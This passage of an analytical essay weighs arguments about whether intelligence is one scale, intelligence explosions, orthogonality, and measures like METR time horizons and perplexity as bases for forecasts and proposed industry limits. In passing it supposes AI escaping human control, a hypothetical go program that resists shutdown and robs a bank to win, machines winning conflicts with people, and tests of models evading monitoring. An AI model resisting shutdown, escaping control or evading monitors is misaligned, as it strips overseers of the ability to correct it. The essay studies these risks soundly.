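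So the first step in Chalmers's second version now looks secure for parts of AI research, such as writing code, and the correlation is plausible for mathematics, where the same models solve open problems. Self-amplification is less certain. When Epoch tested models on its own staff's work, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for a first attempt, and someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. A laboratory could test self-amplification more directly by giving the same research project to several generations of models and measuring how much time each one saves. If the savings grew in step with the models' ability, that would support self-amplification much better than any graph of overall progress does.

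### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections to an explosion

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argues that self-improvement is common and does not lead to explosions. Better robots build better robots, and investors with more money can make more money. Science is perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, yet he judges that physicists made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous fifty years. As one part of a self-improving system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. He also argues that civilisation as a whole, with its books, computers and institutions, designed AI, rather than any individual, and he thinks a single AI will be no more able to design a better AI than a single person is.

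Yudkowsky has a good answer to the point about civilisation. A single system can far surpass all of humanity at chess and go, so Chollet would have to explain why the same can't happen in designing AI. Yudkowsky adds that large groups work together inefficiently. In 1999, for example, Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online with the help of four strong players.

Yudkowsky's answer about growth is less convincing. He points out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite many bottlenecks. That refutes Chollet's claim that systems with bottlenecks cannot grow exponentially, but an economy growing by 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has progressed steadily and blames human bureaucracies, which he does not expect to hamper a single, unified AI. He may be right,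 but science could also be slowing because the remaining problems are harder.

Thorstad develops that possibility using the example of drug research. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The problems themselves get harder, so replacing human researchers with machines will not remove this difficulty.

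Harder problems prevent an explosion only if they get harder fast enough. Suppose that each time AI doubles in ability, the research effort available also doubles. If the next doubling needs twice as much effort as the last, it will take the same amount of time. If it needs three times as much, it will take 50% longer, and progress will slow. If it needs less than twice as much, each doubling will take less time than the one before.

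Thorstad's own figures for computer chips are on the side of this threshold that allows an explosion. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The number doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more effort than the last. If each doubling had also doubled the research effort, harder problems alone would not have stopped an explosion. But people were doing most of the research, so the effort did not double with the chips.

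So the most important objection is that research effort may not keep up with AI's abilities. The first of Thorstad's two reasons to expect this is bottlenecks. If a developer makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. AI researchers have to wait for experiments to run on large computers. If experiments took a third of a project's time and AI did everything else instantly, projects would be only three times faster. Yudkowsky allows for such losses when he guesses that researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might make progress fifty times faster, which would still transform the field.

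Thorstad's other reason is that performance rises much more slowly than the resources used to achieve it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, go, protein folding and weather prediction. Thorstad invites anyone who disagrees to name a measure on which performance grows exponentially.

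This depends on the choice of scale, though. Elo ratings in chess and go are already logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Since Thorstad wrote, researchers have also found a measure that doubles regularly, which Kelly too had said was missing. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double about every seven months but has more recently doubled about every three and a half, which makes it about ten times longer each year. A different unit could give a flatter curve, but hours of work are at least something employers already pay for.

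Thorstad's argument works best against the most extreme forecasts. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. No physical process could follow that curve to the end, and no evidence suggests that AI will follow it for long. But Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Machines could therefore surpass people at many things without an intelligence explosion.

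### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

The word "intelligence" raises a different problem for arguments that such machines would be dangerous. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual argument to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. People conclude from these premises that superintelligent AI could pursue goals that lead to human extinction.

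Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow. A machine that escapes our control would need general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to question whether a task is worth doing. They argue that the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

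Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary go program, AlphaGo+++. The argument requires the program to realise that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone switches it off, but never to realise that some things matter more than winning at go. They see no good reason why the program's thinking should range so widely yet exclude that thought.

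Häggström (2021), who has defended the risk argument, accepts that their version captures an important part of many researchers' thinking. However, a commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum post about the paper, objects that most people who worry about AI believe only that superintelligence might be out of control, not that it definitely would be.

A stronger reply is that a machine could understand a thought without acting on it. A confidence trickster may know that the victims will suffer and use that knowledge to choose what to say. AlphaGo+++ could likewise write a thoughtful essay on why people matter more than go and then carry on trying to win. When it reflects on its goals, it has to judge them by some standard, and that standard may be winning at go. Müller and Cannon consider whether there could be moral insight without motivation, and answer that this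 possibility needs its own argument. They are right, but the assumption that insight would bring motivation needs one too. The risk argument requires only that some capable machine could keep a harmful goal, not that every goal is compatible with every level of intelligence.

The argument that AI could be dangerous also works without the word "intelligence". Someone can argue that a machine good at planning, hacking and persuasion might have goals that conflict with ours, and that people might be unable to stop it. This version uses each term in only one sense. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

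### Drexler's pool of services

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether machine intelligence has to be an entity with goals. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, published in AI Prospects, he says we call children intelligent because of how well they learn, and adults because of what they can do. A person who can no longer form new memories may still be an expert. In people, learning and doing normally go together, but AI developers usually separate them by training a model first and then using it.

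Drexler therefore describes AI as a pool of resources. Companies can run millions of copies of a model, combine it with others and replace it when a better one arrives, and no single agent has to have all these abilities. On this view, AI improves as AI systems perform more and more of the tasks that make up AI research, rather than through a single machine improving itself. People would still decide how to use the results.

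This removes an assumption from the risk argument but does not affect Chalmers's second version, because a company's whole collection of models could have the capacity G and use it to build a better collection. Machines could then collectively surpass people at nearly everything, even if no single machine did. Drexler admits that powerful agents are possible, but thinks they add surprisingly little value because other arrangements work as well and are easier to manage. OpenAI and its rivals have not acted as if they believed this, since they now build agents that work for hours without help. A pool of services could also be dangerous if a few people controlled it and used it against everyone else.

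### Three forecasts that do not mention intelligence

Forecasters who reject the single-scale claim, or want to persuade someone who does, can replace "smarter than people" with more specific predictions.

| Forecast | What would confirm it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will dominate people on a published list of tasks | One system does at least as well as the best people on every task and better on some | How it would do on tasks that are not on the list |
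| Machines will be better than people at AI research | AI systems without human researchers develop better models faster than human teams do | Whether the gains continue, and whether other abilities rise with them |
| Machines will be able to win conflicts with people | They can take and keep control of something, such as a computer network, against people who try to stop them | Whether they would ever want to, or whether anyone would direct them to |

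Each forecast can be true without the others. A system could lead at AI research while failing at ordinary errands, and one that beat people on every listed task might still depend on them for electricity. A system could also win conflicts with people without dominating them. Gorillas are stronger than people and better at finding food in a forest, so people do not dominate them in the strict sense, but people still decide how much forest gorillas have.

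## How the choice of measure changes forecasts and proposed limits

The date at which machines pass people depends on how fast machines improve and on the measure used to compare them. Suppose people score 100 on each of two tasks. A system scores 90 on the first task and gains 20 points a year, and it scores 40 on the second and gains 10 points a year. If the tasks are weighted equally, the system's average starts at 65 and rises 15 points a year, so it reaches 100 in about 2.3 years. Different weights would change the date, as would a higher human benchmark, such as a specialist who scores 150 on both tasks.

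| Measure | Years to pass a typical person (100) | Years to pass a specialist (150) |
|---|---|---|
| First task only | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Equal average | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Weights of 20% and 80% | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Both tasks | 6.0 | 11.0 |

The dates range from six months to eleven years, although every row uses the same facts about the system. Someone who accepts the single-scale claim will think one weighting is right and the others give the wrong date. Someone who shares Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about weights will think each date correctly answers a different question. Crane could accept every row as a prediction about two tasks but deny that any of them gives the date when machines become more intelligent than people.

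Faster progress shrinks the time gaps between measures. If the system gained four times as many points a year, it would pass a typical person on the first task after six or seven weeks and on both tasks after a year and a half. But the choice of measure would matter just as much for a limit on AI, because a limit holds systems at a certain level, and that level depends on the measure.

### Surveys and individual forecasts

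In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do all human work better and more cheaply than human workers. In the results, published in 2024, the median date was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116, 69 years later, when it was about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

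Both forecasts are now old, and they were already changing quickly. A year earlier, the same questions had produced 2060 and 2164. The gap between the task and occupation dates still shows that these researchers did not have one date in mind for machines passing people. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and well defined, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon who is responsible for patients.

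Individual forecasters also predict different milestones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in a November 2026 essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a debate two weeks after the essay, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, and a chance of about 20 per cent that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

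One person could consistently hold both dates, 2030 and 2040, because machines could outdo every expert in 2030 and still need another ten years to replace every plumber and nurse. Patel and Erdil seem to disagree about the next few years, but someone would have to ask them both about the same event to find out by how much.

Definitions of AGI and superintelligence work as thresholds, and they differ in the same ways as the rows and columns of the table. In a report on rumours about OpenAI, Fortune (2025) defined AGI as AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. Under that definition, the date of AGI depends on the machine's weakest ability, as in the last row. Genewein and colleagues' definition requires only "most" cognitive tasks, which allows an earlier date. Fortune also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that superintelligence was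 possible in "a few thousand days", which is about five and a half years if it means 2,000 days and almost fourteen if it means 5,000.

OpenAI has since used a more demanding human threshold. A policy report from the company describes superintelligence as outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them, according to *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026). This threshold is odd because a person who can hand the whole task to an AI will do at least as well as that AI. Machines would therefore outperform people assisted by the same system only when those people made the result worse by interfering, while a threshold based on help from last year's system would rise every year.

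### Extending a line

Many forecasters plot progress on a chart and extend the line, so their dates depend on what the vertical axis measures. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, Altman wrote that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it. In base 10, each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit, so going from $1 billion to $10 billion adds as much as going from $10 million to $100 million.

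Altman's formula assumes that resources produce a single quantity. Unless someone measures that quantity independently, the formula only defines "intelligence" as a rescaled budget. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so a developer with a fixed budget would still gain almost 0.8 of a unit a year. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A forecaster who knew the true figure but ignored better training methods would have expected weaker models.

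Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, measured AI progress by stages of schooling in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school student and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He extended this trend and found it plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

School grades work for children because children's abilities grow together. A sixteen-year-old who can write an essay can also remember last week's lesson and find her way home. GPT-4 could write the essay but was very poor at storing new memories, so no grade describes it well. The scale also stops at the best human experts, so it cannot measure how far a machine exceeds them. Aschenbrenner's prediction about AI research is more useful than the grades he based it on, because anyone can check it without assigning GPT-4 a grade.

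The Epoch Capabilities Index does not compare models with people. Epoch AI reports that since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025. Adding 14 points a year gives about 169 for November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, which put it about four months ahead of that trend.

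That is a good result for what Ho and colleagues call a "naive forecast", but the forecast depends on a constant rate of progress, and the rate has changed before. Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the index to April 2024. A forecaster who drew the line a month earlier would have expected roughly half the progress that followed. Extending the line also predicts only a score, not the date when machines would pass people.

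### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI models in terms of human working time. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, most of them in software, and have a model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent success rate. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, as 4 hours and 50 minutes.

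A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is a little over five doublings from there. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, a model would reach a month's work in three years. At the recent rate, which is twice as fast according to *METR Time Horizons*, it would take a year and a half.

Doubling a horizon doubles the length of the tasks it covers, but not necessarily their difficulty. Copying out addresses can take a day, and so can finding a subtle error in a proof. METR's longer tasks also tend to need more specialised knowledge than its short ones, so a rising horizon reflects growing expertise as well as the ability to work for longer without losing track or making mistakes.

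The length of a task depends on who does it. An engineer who has worked on a program for years may fix a fault in it several times faster than a contractor who has never seen it. A model's horizon also depends on the success rate required. In METR's original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50 per cent but only about 15 minutes at 80 per cent. A 50 per cent success rate is good enough for someone who can immediately check the work and try again, but not for someone steering a ship.

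This kind of scale suits people who think we can judge machines only by human standards. But it can't assign a length to tasks no person can do, and those may be the tasks on which machines surpass us most. Measuring also takes more human time as horizons grow, because somebody has to spend a month on a month-long task before METR can use it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) cites a November 2026 METR update whose title describes the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

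### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers could use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, to limit progress as well as predict it. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of text.

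Models predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that came next in a text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the surprisal of each token is −log₂ of its probability, here 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, and the perplexity is 2², or 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were picking from four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have an average surprisal of 1.33 bits and a perplexity of about 2.5. It could also compress the text further, storing these tokens in 4 bits instead of 6.

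OpenAI publishes log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measured on its own internal code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists Pachocki's figures, which are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

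How soon models reach Pachocki's window depends on which part of the curve one extends. Getting there from 0.76 would take about three years at the rate Cotra and Denain found for the years up to early 2026, but about five months at the faster rate since then.

Even a correct forecast of a model's loss would not reveal what the model could do at that level. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky pointing out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki's scale is marked with the levels at which past abilities appeared, so it may well show that another will appear soon, but not which one.

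Perplexity also fails to rank people and machines sensibly. When Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people at predicting the next token in 2022, people did worse than fairly small language models. By this measure, machines had passed us before ChatGPT existed, when they could do hardly anyone's job. People don't read by assigning probabilities to tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well people understand a text.

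### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. He writes that publishing the figures helps OpenAI's competitors, but he thinks the need for shared safety measures is urgent enough to justify it.

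Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits in general. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes OpenAI's two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals matched its makers', if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

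In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build it than surrender control of the future. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if somebody independent decides when a limit may be loosened, but it is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, because pressure from rivals gives a company a strong reason to find them sufficient.

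OpenAI's two posts are also hard to reconcile. A limit on how capable machines become *relative to people* needs a scale on which people have a useful place, and the measure OpenAI suggests does not give them one. Developers could still agree to stop at a number such as 0.70, but they would be choosing it based on what earlier models could do, not on how machines compare with people.

### Kaplan's reply

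Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December with the loss curve of Anthropic's own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models, which he scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, and Faisal gives the figures.

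| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but their capability scores differ by more than 15 points. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. A safety limit needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give only a lower bound.

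The two measures also give different pictures of past AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Loss alone would have suggested that progress had nearly stopped in those years, yet Epoch's index rose faster. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but the indexes showed no matching change in trend. According to Techkoll, METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss depends on a model's immediate prediction of each token, whereas a benchmark may let the model write thousands of tokens before it answers. If newer models gained less from writing at length than earlier ones did, a sharp improvement in their predictions could produce only an ordinary gain on benchmarks.

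Companies cannot easily compare their losses either, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need 10 bits to store a sentence. If one divides it into five tokens and the other into four, the first has a loss of 2 bits per token and the second 2.5, although they predict the sentence equally well. Measuring loss per character solves this problem, but companies must still choose which text to use. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, which recent training emphasises. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did not compare models by their loss on a fixed set of texts, because the models had learned from different data. They used benchmarks instead, and found in small experiments that better data had contributed about three times as much as better models to the efficiency of pretraining from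 2019 to 2025.

Kaplan also worries about how developers would respond to a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), they could change the measured number by changing how they train or how they format the test. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the riskier way to make models more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that they might use the waiting time to find better training methods, then advance faster once the limit loosened.

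### How much a perplexity limit would slow progress

These objections show that a limit on perplexity would not fully stop AI progress, but it could still slow it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated by how much. He took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its perplexity before later training. These two factors accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in scores.

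Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best scores among open models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress would have continued if perplexity had stayed fixed. Under a limit, a 20-point gain would then take 2.9 years instead of 1.5. Ivanov concludes that the limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and adds that this may even be the right amount of slowing.

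He measured perplexity on web text and miscellaneous data as well as code, and the choice of data hardly affected the result, which counts against Ord's objection. The figure is less certain to apply to the leading companies, whose models are not open. Those companies would also be working under a limit, which the makers of these 19 models were not, so they would have more reason to look for gains elsewhere.

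A company could cheat a limit on perplexity in some simple ways. Ivanov imagines a model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one, however capable the model is. An inspector would notice the missing letter but might miss a subtler version of the trick. Enforcing the limit therefore requires inspectors who can examine how a company trained its models as well as the perplexity it reports.

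### Limits on an average and limits on named abilities

Kaplan would replace the single number with a set of measures. As Faisal describes it, the set contains a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the results. A capability score includes the gains from reinforcement learning that loss leaves out, but it depends on which benchmarks are chosen. Epoch's index gives o3 a score of 147, and Anthropic's version of the index gives it 149.

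A worse problem with limiting any composite score is that a dangerous ability can increase while the score stays the same. Suppose regulators limit the average of two abilities, hacking and translation, to 80. A system that scores 80 on both is at the limit, and so is one that scores 100 on hacking and 60 on translation. A developer could stay within the limit while improving its model's hacking by making it worse at translation. The average matters to people who want a generally useful assistant, but the risk to a bank's computers depends on the hacking score.

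Safety frameworks that AI companies publish name particular abilities. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, researchers can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. If 5 per cent succeed alone and 30 per cent succeed with the model, regulators have a reason to act. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide how intelligent the model is or whether it has passed the human level.

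The best argument for keeping a general score as well is that limits on named abilities only cover dangers someone has thought of. Where abilities have tended to rise together, a sudden jump in the general score is a reason to look for new dangers, even if the score doesn't measure a real quantity. Kaplan's combination of the two therefore makes sense, and people on both sides of the argument about intelligence could accept it.

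The same is true of forecasts about named tasks. Apollo Research, which studies risks from AI, compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores and tested them on the past results of 38 models. Some methods predict the score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predict a general score, then use that to predict the benchmark score. One of these, which uses ratings based on people's votes between chatbots, performed well enough that the researchers chose it to forecast progress in programming and cybersecurity. Someone who thinks that intelligence is many things, or a human judgement, can still use a general score this way as long as it keeps predicting well.

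Forecasts of economic effects can weight each task by what people pay for it, but those weights shift as machines improve. Suppose an economy spends $50 billion on each of two kinds of work, and machines take over one of them at a tenth of the price. If people buy the same amount as before, they now spend $5 billion on that work and $50 billion on the other. Machines do half of the work measured at the old prices, but only 9 per cent measured at the new ones. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", could therefore be met under one set of prices and not the other. A forecast of how many people will have jobs in 2030, or what they will earn, avoids this problem, and a government can plan for either without knowing whether machines are more intelligent than people.
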